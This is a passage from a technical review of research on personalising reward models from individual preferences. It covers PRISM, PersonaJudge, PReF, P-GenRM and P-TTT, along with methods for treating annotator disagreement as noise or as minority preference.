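| Information added | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, combined with others' opinions of each model | +0.02 |
| Reasons the person gave for choices in other conversations | −0.17 |
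| Personal feature weights, learned from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Models the person had favoured in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |

The largest gain, 0.13 percentage points, is about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. Only the gain from written feedback was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was one of 12 such comparisons, made without correcting for the number of tests. Replacing the basic model with a more flexible one, which also used no information about the individual, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

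Participants whose written feedback in earlier conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their relative priorities on the survey did not predict this difference. The researchers' rules for finding these requests probably caught only about a fifth of them, so a better search might improve predictions more. A developer could also ask people how long they want answers to be.

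PRISM participants differed in what they preferred. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would mark a response down for being longer. But participants had a median of only six conversations, which was too few to identify those people. Estimates of each person's weights from one half of their conversations had almost no correlation with estimates from the other half (0.02 on average across features).

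### Does it have to be this person's history?

Examples of past choices can help a model just by showing how the task works, even if the model learns nothing about the individual from them. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing a person's examples with other people's.

Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness or harmlessness. Each task had 21 annotators, who each judged 100 pairs and could choose "neutral". Language models then predicted an annotator's choice on 60 of those pairs after seeing one to eight examples from the other 40.

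| Examples given to the model | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The same annotator's | 47.7% | 51.5% |
| Other annotators' | 45.0% | 47.1% |

These are averages over four language models and several kinds of example. The right person's examples beat other people's by a statistically significant margin on both tasks, so they did contain personal information. But the comparison may overstate their value on helpfulness. With no examples, the models were right 49.6% of the time on the full set of pairs, which is slightly larger than the set in the table, so other people's examples may have misled them. Compared with having no examples, the right person's examples improved accuracy by only 1.4 points on helpfulness and 2.8 on harmlessness.

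After judging the pairs, annotators watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions. Adding these explanations to the examples raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Adding logs of clicks, scrolling and mouse movements lowered accuracy. The explanations took about five minutes per pair to collect, compared with under a minute for the judgement itself.

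The researchers recommend using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, which reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. That was 9.9 and 5.8 points better than the same model without examples. However, this was one of 64 set-ups they tried, so some of its lead is probably luck. All four language models are now old, and newer ones may learn more from the same examples.

On average, the models were not significantly more accurate than a baseline that always guessed each annotator's most common answer, such as "neutral".

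Other people's judgements of the same pair predicted an individual's choice better. Three annotators judged each pair, and an individual's label matched the majority about 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness.

These figures overstate how well the majority predicts a person's choice, because the majority includes that person's own vote. If 20% of labels dissent from the majority, about 60% of pairs split two to one. Two of the three annotators, picked at random, will agree on a third of the split pairs and on all the others, or about 60% of pairs in total. For helpfulness, the figure is about 53%. These estimates leave out any pairs on which all three annotators chose differently, which would lower both figures. Even so, copying one other annotator's answer would match a person's choice about as often as the recommended set-up did. But that annotator has to have judged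 the same pair, so this method can't help a reward model score a new response.

He and colleagues also tested their models on cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority. Predicting the majority label would always be wrong in these cases, while the models were right 37% of the time on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. They regard this as evidence that the models captured individual preferences, but it is weak evidence on its own, since random guessing among the three options would be right 33% of the time.

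Helpfulness judgments were hardest to predict for the annotators who chose "neutral" most often. Ten people did both tasks, and those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). The habit is stable within a person, but it shows how they use the form rather than what they like.

The difference between predicting scores and predicting preferences also matters in the other datasets. Sensitivity to toxic language predicts how harshly someone will rate a conversation, but not necessarily which of two conversations they will find worse. In PRISM, learning personal feature weights improved predictions of the scores people gave but not of how they ranked the responses. Knowing that someone gives low scores to everything doesn't help predict which response they prefer, which is what a reward model has to do. Researchers who measure success by predicting scores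 may therefore overestimate how well past ratings predict preferences.

Such habits are unlikely to explain the whole advantage of using the right person's examples. When He and colleagues gave a model more than one example, they balanced "neutral" answers against clear preferences, so the examples did not show how often a person chose "neutral". This may also be why the models struggled to do better than guessing that person's most common answer.

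### Finding the one fact that matters

A long profile may contain the fact that determines which response a person prefers, but the model still has to identify it. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tested this with 288 synthetic users. Each user combined one of 18 sets of real answers to the World Values Survey with one of 16 sets of style preferences, such as concise or detailed and warm or formal. Each profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style.

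GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in the values they expressed, their style, or both. The correct choice was the response that fitted the profile. The profile's values decided four of every six comparisons, and its style preferences decided the other two.

Giving reward models and automated judges either the values or the style preferences improved accuracy by 12.11% in aggregate. The figure is probably in percentage points, because the paper also writes a 25-point gap as 25%. With the full profile, the accuracy of the best of the six models rose from 42% to about 75%.

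The researchers had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when it saw just the relevant facts. The best model therefore scored about 25 points below what was possible with just the one or two relevant sentences. Most of that gap presumably arose because the models had to find those facts among 200 others, though GPT-4.1 was not one of the six models tested and may be a better judge.

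Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by five or six points when it had information about values, but did not help every model. In one comparison about religion, the deciding statement, "God is not important in my life", was in a long list of opinions on neighbours, immigration, trust in institutions and other subjects. GPT-4.1 Mini first chose the response that affirmed faith. When asked to reason step by step, it found the statement and chose the secular response.

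The models also gave style too much weight. When one response matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, and the prompt did not say which mattered more, the models favoured style by about 33 percentage points. The bias remained when the profile contained only four statements about values and four about style, with at least one about the relevant value, so the style preferences being easier to find does not fully explain it.

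This benchmark measures how well models use a profile, not how well a profile predicts what people prefer. Its users always prefer the response that matches their survey answers. The PRISM results show that real people don't always do this, so a model that scored 100% on the benchmark could still be wrong about many of them.

### Do people want a chatbot to use what it knows?

Chatbots increasingly store facts about their users and use them in later conversations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested whether people prefer answers written with such facts. The 87 participants used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile of themselves and a list of their recent requests, and added events from the past month. For each request, a language model wrote one answer with nine relevant facts about the participant and one without any, and the participant chose between them.

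| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with personal facts | Preferred the answer without | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use them only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Overall, giving the model personal facts did not make its answers more popular, and pushing it to use them made them less popular. The result also varied by model. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred the personalised answer more often than the other with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the personalised answer only 31% of the time and the other 60%. The researchers had picked requests where the facts substantially changed the answer, so the table does not show how people would react across all their conversations.

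Reward models can make this problem worse. Across 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, they favoured the personalised answer 45% of the time. A Skywork reward model that saw the personal facts chose the personalised answer 81% of the time. It seems to have treated any mention of the user's life as a sign of a good answer. The model matched participants' choices 53% of the time with the facts, down from 59% without them.

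Using participants' choices to learn when personal facts are welcome gave better results. The model combined general features of the answers, such as length and headings, with judgements about whether the facts were relevant and whether the answer assumed too much about the user. It correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people it had not trained on, compared with 67.0% for the general features alone. The model used the same weights for everyone, so the gain came from learning a shared preference about how a chatbot should use personal facts, rather than what a particular person likes.

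People's inconsistency limits how accurately any such model can predict their preferences. In the three-day retest mentioned earlier, participants chose the same answer again for 74% of the pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and for 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore trained and tested their model only on strong preferences, and describe its 72.8% accuracy as close to the 74% consistency rate.

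But the rate at which people repeat their own choices doesn't set a limit on a model's accuracy, just as the agreement between experts didn't. Ignoring ties, a person who picks their favourite about 85% of the time will repeat their choice 74% of the time, and a model that always predicted the favourite would be right 85% of the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from 46 comparisons by at most ten people, but it suggests that predictions could still improve.

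## How do reward models adapt to one person, and do they use what they are given?

A reward model can use a person's past choices to adapt its scores to them by fitting a mix of a few shared reward functions to that person, taking the choices as part of its prompt, or adjusting some of its parameters. These methods often work well on simulated users. With real people, they have improved predictions by a few percentage points or not at all. Some models predict better when given a person's history, even though their predictions depend little on which responses the person chose.

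### A personal mix of shared scores

Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more choices than most people will ever make. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume instead that people's tastes differ along a few shared dimensions. Their method, PReF, gives every response several scores, and gives every person a weight for each score:

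reward for person i = λᵢ₁ × φ₁ + λᵢ₂ × φ₂ + …

Reward factorisation uses the same scores φ for everyone but gives each person their own weights λ. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to a person's rewards, then gives the chance that they prefer A to B.

Suppose each of the two explanations of Schrödinger's cat gets one score for technical depth and one for ease of reading. Ana weights depth at 1 and ease at 0.5. Ben weights depth at 0.2 and ease at 1.5.

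| | Depth | Ease | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Response B | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The model uses the same two scores to predict opposite choices for Ana and Ben. A leads by 1.5 for Ana, so the model predicts an 82% chance that she prefers it. B leads by 1.1 for Ben, which gives a 75% chance that he prefers B.

In practice, nobody names the dimensions in advance. PReF learns the scores and weights together from a table of choices with one row per person and one column per preference pair. It first extracts the main patterns in the table, then adjusts the scores and weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, while penalising large weights. Many combinations of scores and weights produce the same rewards (doubling a score and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged), so a learned score may not match any taste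 a person would recognise.

This training works only if several people have judged the same pairs. PRISM has only one person per prompt, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the preferences of 50 people for each prompt.

A new user answers 10 to 20 comparisons, and the method estimates their weights by logistic regression while leaving the shared scores fixed. It picks each comparison to reduce uncertainty about the weights. For example, Ana's choice of A could mean that she values depth or that she cares little about ease, and a pair that differs only in ease would help show which is true. In one experiment, 15 comparisons picked this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

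Weights estimated from only a few answers can be badly wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents a person's taste as a normal distribution, whose spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. A neural network turns each past choice into an estimate with its own variance, and the method combines these estimates, giving more influence to those with lower variance. If one choice suggests a value of 1 with a variance of 0.25, and another suggests 3 with a variance of 1, the combined estimate is 1.4 with a variance of 0.2.

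Each shared reward function also has a distribution in the same space, and the functions closest to the person's distribution get the most weight. The method took 0.6 milliseconds to calculate a new user's weights from a few of their past choices. Methods that have to optimise the weights for each user, including PReF, took 83 to 114 milliseconds.

### Do the personal weights add anything?

A factorised model can beat an existing reward model without learning anything about individuals, because it also learns what the people in its training data like on average. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two effects by splitting each person's weights:

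personal weights = population weights + personal deviation

If Ana and Ben were the whole population, the population weights would be 0.6 for depth and 1.0 for ease. Ana's deviations would be +0.4 and −0.5, and Ben's would be −0.4 and +0.5. With the population weights alone, A leads by 0.2, so the model predicts A for both people and is wrong about Ben. Adding his deviations corrects the mistake. The researchers measure what the deviations contribute by setting them all to zero after training and checking how much accuracy changes.

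On choices by 200 annotators from Community Alignment, the Skywork reward model that the researchers started from ordered 64% of unseen pairs correctly, and their full model ordered 67%. Removing every personal deviation changed the full model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the gain came from the population weights.

Too little data does not obviously explain the result, because the deviations did not help even for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs each. Too little variety in the responses is also an unlikely explanation, since Community Alignment deliberately varied the values its responses expressed. For people outside the training data, deviations estimated from five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with the population weights. In PRISM, too, weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than weights fitted to somebody else.

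Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method can detect personal tastes by creating 60 simulated users with known tastes, many of them opposed. In one test, a single set of scores for everyone was right 52% of the time, while each user's own weights were right 91% of the time. They also planted a preference in the real PRISM data by altering the numbers that represent the responses, so that one group of participants liked a feature and another disliked it. When the planted preference was half as large as the typical difference between two responses, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

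PRISM therefore has enough choices per person to reveal a strong preference of this kind. The method could still miss a weaker preference, or one that the Skywork model's representation of the text does not capture. So the researchers limit their conclusion to what their method could recover, and do not claim that people lack individual preferences.

They also found an error in the published code for LoRe, an earlier factorised model. The code stored preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. Accuracy reached about 98%. When they formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from.

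### Past choices in the prompt

A language model can also receive a person's past choices as text, with no personal weights at all. P-GenRM, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *P-GenRM*, is a generative reward model, meaning that it writes out an evaluation before giving its scores. It works in three steps:

1. Use a sample of the person's past choices to describe the person and what they probably want from this request.
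2. Turn the description into a list of criteria with weights.
3. Score each response against the criteria.

A person's criteria can change with the request, which fixed personal weights do not allow for. For example, someone may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on example evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for predicting the person's choice and up to 0.5 for an evaluation that covered the person's stated preferences. In the last stage, they added progressively harder pairs. A new user supplies past choices and, optionally, explicit criteria.

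The test used conversations from Chatbot Arena and PRISM that other researchers had selected as difficult and suitable for personalisation. All the models in the table are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no personal information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted with past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuned, one set of scores for everyone | 67.2% | 63.3% |
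| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 evaluations | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM was 5.5 points more accurate on Chatbot Arena than the fine-tuned model with one set of scores for everyone, and 2.0 points more accurate on PRISM. With a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the advantages were 2.3 and 2.8 points. Access to personal information may not explain all of this advantage, because P-GenRM also reasons in writing before it scores a response, which could improve its predictions even for an average person.

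The last row averages 16 evaluations based on the person's own choices with eight based on the choices of people with similar tastes. Averaging mainly reduces random variation between evaluations. Averaging 32 evaluations based only on the person's own choices gave almost the same result (75.6% and 67.7%), so the choices of similar people added little.

Another variant does suggest that P-GenRM's predictions depend on whose choices it receives. Accuracy was 73.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM with eight evaluations based on the person's own choices, compared with 66.9% and 57.7% with eight based only on similar people's choices. This difference of seven or eight points is larger than the one He and colleagues found when they swapped annotators' examples. But as in their study, someone else's choices may mislead the model, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the person's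 own history over no history.

### What a choice leaves out

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* argues that a model cannot adapt correctly to every new person from the choices in its prompt alone, because choices do not show how strong a preference is. It proposes adding the time each choice took.

The argument uses a standard model of decisions from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until they reach a threshold. The stronger the preference, the sooner they tend to reach it. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let d be the gap between the two rewards. In the paper's units,

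d = average choice / (2 × average response time)

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing A | Average choice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.083 |

The gap doubles between the last two rows, but the average choice barely changes because the person already picks A almost every time. The average time falls by nearly half, so it still indicates how strong the preference is.

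The impossibility proof covers only a single-layer model that averages the past choices and applies one fixed linear transformation. Such a model can't undo the flattening of the average choice for every possible person. The proof doesn't support the paper's broader claim that the limit applies even to expressive models with unlimited data. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough varied choices, without response times.

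Response times may still help when choices are few. The researchers tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods and would receive one food at random. They held out some participants as a new type of person. Adding response times raised the model's accuracy for this new type from 63.1% to 70.5% when it had 16 past choices, and from 58.1% to 60.5% when it had only four.

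It is unclear whether this would apply to chatbot responses. People take longer to read long answers whatever they think of them, and a slow choice may mean that someone was interrupted. The formula also needs averages. The researchers' method gets these by combining several people with the same tastes, but a chatbot would usually have only one response time per comparison.

### Swapping the labels

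Improved accuracy does not prove that a model has used a person's choices. Past examples also contain prompts and responses, and a model might pick up patterns in these without connecting them to the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, designed a test that changes only the labels:

1. Give the model four of a user's past pairs and have it predict which of two new responses the user prefers.
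2. If the prediction is right, swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in enough of the past pairs that the correct answer reverses. Leave all the text as it was.
3. Ask for a new prediction and check whether it reverses too.

Suppose a user's history shows that they always choose the more helpful of two responses, even when it is less honest. After the swap, the history shows a user who puts honesty first, so a model that uses the history should now pick the other response.

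Reward models trained to take past choices in their prompts reversed their predictions only 14% of the time, on average across three datasets and two small language models. They did make some use of the past choices, because including them raised training accuracy on one dataset from about 49% to between 97% and nearly 100%. But accuracy on unseen pairs was only 52% to 53%, so the models had apparently memorised accidental patterns in the past choices. The researchers suggest that the models relied on shortcuts such as recognising earlier questions.

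An explicit instruction to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. It raised the reversal rate from 7% to 9% on one dataset and lowered it from 21% to 8% on another. Pitis and colleagues found a similar problem in 2024, when some models kept their usual preferences despite instructions to rate responses at random.

The 14% figure isn't necessarily a general limit on what models can learn from a prompt. A model that ignored the history would be right about half the time on evenly balanced pairs and would never reverse its prediction, so reward models that do little better than chance on new pairs are bound to have low reversal rates. The two language models had 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Larger ones may connect labels to responses more reliably, as P-GenRM's sensitivity to whose choices it receives suggests.

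The test also needs simulated users, because nobody knows what a real person would choose if half of their earlier choices had gone the other way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues kept only the swaps for which the dataset's rules clearly implied the opposite answer. With real people, the closest practical substitute is to replace their history with somebody else's.

### Updating the model on each choice

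Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose storing a user's past choices in the model's parameters instead of its prompt. Their method, P-TTT, is a form of test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting a small set of parameters while it is in use. The user supplies four past pairs, the method makes one adjustment for each, and the adjusted model scores new responses without the history in its prompt.

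The adjustment compares the lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected responses inside the model. In a simplified form, the score of a new response changes by

step size × sum over past pairs of (chosen − rejected) · new response

where the dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. New responses gain if they resemble what the person chose and lose if they resemble what the person rejected.

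Suppose Ana chose response A, with 3 for depth and 1 for ease, over B, with 1 and 2. The difference is (2, −1). A new response C has 2 and 0, while D has 0 and 2. Their dot products with this difference are 4 and −2. With a step size of 0.5, C's reward rises by 2 and D's falls by 1, which moves the gap by 3 in favour of C.

Reversing Ana's choice would move the gap by 3 in favour of D. The researchers prove that, in any one-layer model, swapping all the labels produces an equal and opposite adjustment. Whether the prediction also reverses depends on the gap before the adjustment. If the gap favoured C by 1, it becomes 4 with the original labels and −2 with the swapped ones, so the prediction reverses. If it favoured C by 5, it becomes 8 with the original labels and 2 with the swapped ones, so the model predicts C both times.

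In the experiments, P-TTT's predictions reversed 78% of the time. The formula builds this behaviour in, so it matters more whether the method predicts preferences better. The table gives its accuracy on unseen pairs with the smaller of the two language models.

| Reward model | Two user types | Four user types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of scores for everyone | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
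| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Small set of parameters fine-tuned for each user | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

P-TTT was the most accurate method on all three datasets, and it was 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than putting the past choices in the prompt. However, all of the users were simulated. In the first dataset, one type of user always prefers the response rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always prefers the one rated higher for honesty. Both types appear in the training data, so the model only has to work out from four choices which type a user is. In PersonalLLM, each user is a different weighted combination of ten existing reward models.

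### A personal benchmark without the person

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test reward models on pairs of responses that differ only in how well they fit one person's preferences. It starts with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. The benchmark always counts the first response as correct.

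The researchers mostly tested reward models without giving them any information about the person. If only personal preference separated the responses, these models should have been right about half the time. Most scored between 60% and 75%, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72% to 76% depending on the subject.

A score of 75% without a profile mainly shows that many of the right answers do not depend on knowing the person. Ma and colleagues describe the result as evidence that current models struggle with personalisation, but they also attribute it to an overlap between what these individuals wanted and what people want in general. For example, someone who asks how to start painting may have a personal criterion about affordable materials, but many other people would also prefer an answer that mentions them.

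The benchmark's quality ratings are consistent with this. Human annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the rejected ones were worse on general quality as well as on the personal criteria.

| Quality | Correct responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Personal criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

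The differences in general quality are small, as the researchers emphasise, but they all favour the correct response. If they occur in many of the pairs, a model could do considerably better than chance by choosing the response that seems more helpful. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a further advantage because it was judging text it had written.

Ma and colleagues report that adding a person's raw profile, which contained up to ten of the person's earlier questions and descriptions, made standard reward models less accurate. They attribute this to a mismatch with the models' training, which had included only prompts and responses.

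So a high score on this benchmark is not enough to show that a model personalises well. If a model scored 75% without a profile and 78% with one, only the extra three points could come from the profile. A personal benchmark could avoid this problem by pairing each question with two people who want different things, as Pitis and colleagues did with contexts in their pizza dataset.

### Simulated users and real people

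Whether personalisation seems to work depends heavily on whose preferences a study uses. Lee and colleagues tested their method on simulated users from PersonalLLM and on real participants in PRISM. On the most diverse simulated users, it was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a model trained on the same data that scored responses the same way for everyone. On PRISM, the figures were 61.8% and 60.1%. The personal information removed about half of the errors for simulated users, but only about one in 23 for real people.

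Even with simulated users, results depended on how a method used the information. On the same PersonalLLM data, four earlier personalised methods scored between 86.6% and 89.0%, all below the model with one set of scores. One of them, PReF, was right 94.4% of the time for users in its training data and 81.1% for new ones. It had evidently learned the training users' weights well, but its estimates for new users were too poor to be useful.

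Results on simulated users also vary between studies that use the same source, because the way each dataset is built determines how much disagreement there is for personalisation to explain. A model that gave every user the same scores predicted about 90% of preferences correctly in Lee and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM, but only 49% in the version that Wang, Zhao and colleagues used. Users in the first version must have agreed on most pairs, while those in the second apparently agreed on few of the pairs tested.

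Simulated users also suit factorised models because of how they are constructed. For one group, Shenfeld and colleagues listed seven characteristics, such as length and formality, and gave each user preferences about two of them. Language models then made choices according to those preferences. These users differ along a few dimensions, as PReF assumes, and apply the same preferences to every prompt.

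In a test of PReF based on PRISM, automated judges stood in for the participants and compared personalised responses with ordinary ones. PReF's responses won 77% of the time after a user had answered five comparisons and 80% after ten. Responses that followed instructions the participants had written themselves won 62% of the time. The judges may apply a simulated preference more consistently than people apply their real ones, so these results may not mean that a few comparisons reveal more about people than their own instructions do.

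Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF estimated each person's weights from their first 15 choices, using scores that the model had learned from simulated users. The other 15 comparisons paired GPT-4o's default answer with a version adjusted to the person's weights. Volunteers preferred the adjusted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

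This seems to conflict with Eldagla and colleagues' finding that personal weights added nothing for real people, but the studies measured different things. Eldagla and colleagues predicted choices between existing responses, which may not have differed much in ways people disagree about. PReF produced new responses meant to differ along the dimensions it had learned, so real differences in taste had more chance to affect the results.

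The volunteers may also have preferred the adjusted answers for reasons mostly unrelated to their individual weights. If most people like answers that are a little shorter or warmer than GPT-4o's default, answers adjusted in that direction for everyone would win more than half the comparisons. Showing each volunteer some answers adjusted to another volunteer's weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

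## Should disagreement be removed, averaged or kept?

Developers have to decide how to handle conflicting labels, even when they don't know what caused the conflict. They can remove labels that look like mistakes, combine all the labels, preserve the differences between people, adapt to each user, or adopt an explicit rule for whose preferences take priority. Each option has a good argument for it but suits only some kinds of disagreement.

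### Estimating who is reliable

The argument for removal is that some labels are simply wrong, and a model trained on them learns the mistakes. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. It assumes that every preference pair has one true preference (A, B or a tie), which nobody observes directly. The researchers describe this as a statistical summary of the votes rather than an objectively correct answer. The method estimates it together with the reliability of each annotator:

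1. Start with provisional estimates of the true preferences.
2. For each annotator, calculate how often they vote A, B or tie when the estimated truth is A, when it is B, and when it is a tie.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible truth for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose two annotators who are each right 60% of the time vote for A, and one who is right 90% of the time votes for B. If we ignore ties, the chance of these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is the true preference, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is. If A and B were equally likely before the votes, B has an 80% chance of being the true preference, so the method overrules the majority.

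This is useful if the dissenter is an expert who spotted an error. But the method judges annotators by how often they match the estimated truth, which comes from everyone's votes, so an annotator with unusual tastes will look unreliable. If someone matches it only 20% of the time, the method even counts their votes in reverse, so a vote for B multiplies the odds in favour of A by four. Such cases are probably rare in MultiPref, where most annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues attribute the scores below 0.4 mainly to annotators who had labelled very few pairs.

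The method then drops every pair whose most probable truth is a tie. On MultiPref this removes 29% of pairs, compared with 12% when all votes count equally. The remaining pairs get a weight that depends on how far the annotators agree:

weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(s / λ))

Here s is 1 minus the entropy of the votes for A and B, with reliable annotators' votes counting for more, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises with s. When λ is 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly divided pair 0.5, so disagreement reduces a pair's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

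The researchers tested the method on two benchmarks in which an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The table shows how often the judge preferred the answers of a small Llama 3 model trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation. The AlpacaEval 2 figures include a correction for answer length.

| Treatment of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
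|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Drop the pairs annotators were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Reliability estimates and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from re-estimating the labels and dropping the ties. The results varied with the language model and training method. In the best case, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 73.1% to 80.1%, while a few other scores fell slightly. Comparing this method with one that simply drops the same number of closely contested pairs would show how much the reliability estimates contribute.

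The method also raised most scores on HelpSteer2, which is surprising because that dataset does not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues instead treated each rating's position in the data as an annotator, which gave them six "annotators" for a dataset that drew on roughly 1,000 people. They found systematic differences between these positions, but the improvement is very unlikely to have come from knowing which individuals were reliable.

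### Leaving suspicious labels out

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, look for bad labels without using annotators' identities. Their method, SelectiveRM, relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the cheapest way to match one collection of items with another. Here, the items are the recorded labels and the reward model's predictions. The cost of a match is

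distance between the two texts + difference between the label and the prediction

A label is a poor match if it differs a lot from what the model predicts for similar texts. Ordinary optimal transport has to match all the data, so the model would still learn from these labels. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share of the data and leaves out the worst matches, which it recalculates as training proceeds.

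For example, suppose annotators label eight of ten very similar replies as helpful and two as unhelpful, and the model predicts that all ten are helpful. If the method keeps 80% of the labels, it will leave out the two unhelpful ones. That is the right result if someone clicked the wrong button. But if those labels came from people who found the tone patronising, the model won't be trained on their objection.

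The researchers converted the ratings in three datasets into binary labels, flipped some of the training labels, and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows the mean squared error on the test data.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best earlier denoising method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

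SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three, although an earlier method had already achieved most of the improvement. Using SelectiveRM as the reward model also made a language model's answers somewhat safer, according to an automated judge. A small Qwen model's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests.

### A corrected error or a silenced minority?

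Pan and colleagues knew that the labels they had flipped were wrong, so their experiment is good evidence that SelectiveRM can correct errors. But the flipped labels didn't represent anyone's preferences, so the experiment doesn't test how the method treats a minority's preferences. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent across similar texts than wrong ones, and that systematic errors could make it fail. A minority's preferences may also follow a systematic pattern that is less common than the majority's.

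Their estimates of noise in existing datasets show how easily the two can be confused. Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that seem unlikely given the rest of the data, flagged 4% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that merges helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so many of its labels may look wrong only because the criterion is missing.

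Huang and colleagues used real disagreements but measured success with an automated judge. Removing mistakes should improve the judge's verdicts, but so should removing minority preferences that the judge does not share. The results do not show whether the annotators whose votes lost influence would like the new model more or less.

A better test would be to show annotators their rejected labels and ask which ones they stand by and why. Researchers could also report results separately for annotators who often disagree with the majority.

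### Five ways to handle the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how different ways of handling disagreement change a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy or as an empathetic person.

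About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed at least slightly in 85% of cases. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models. GPT-4o mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
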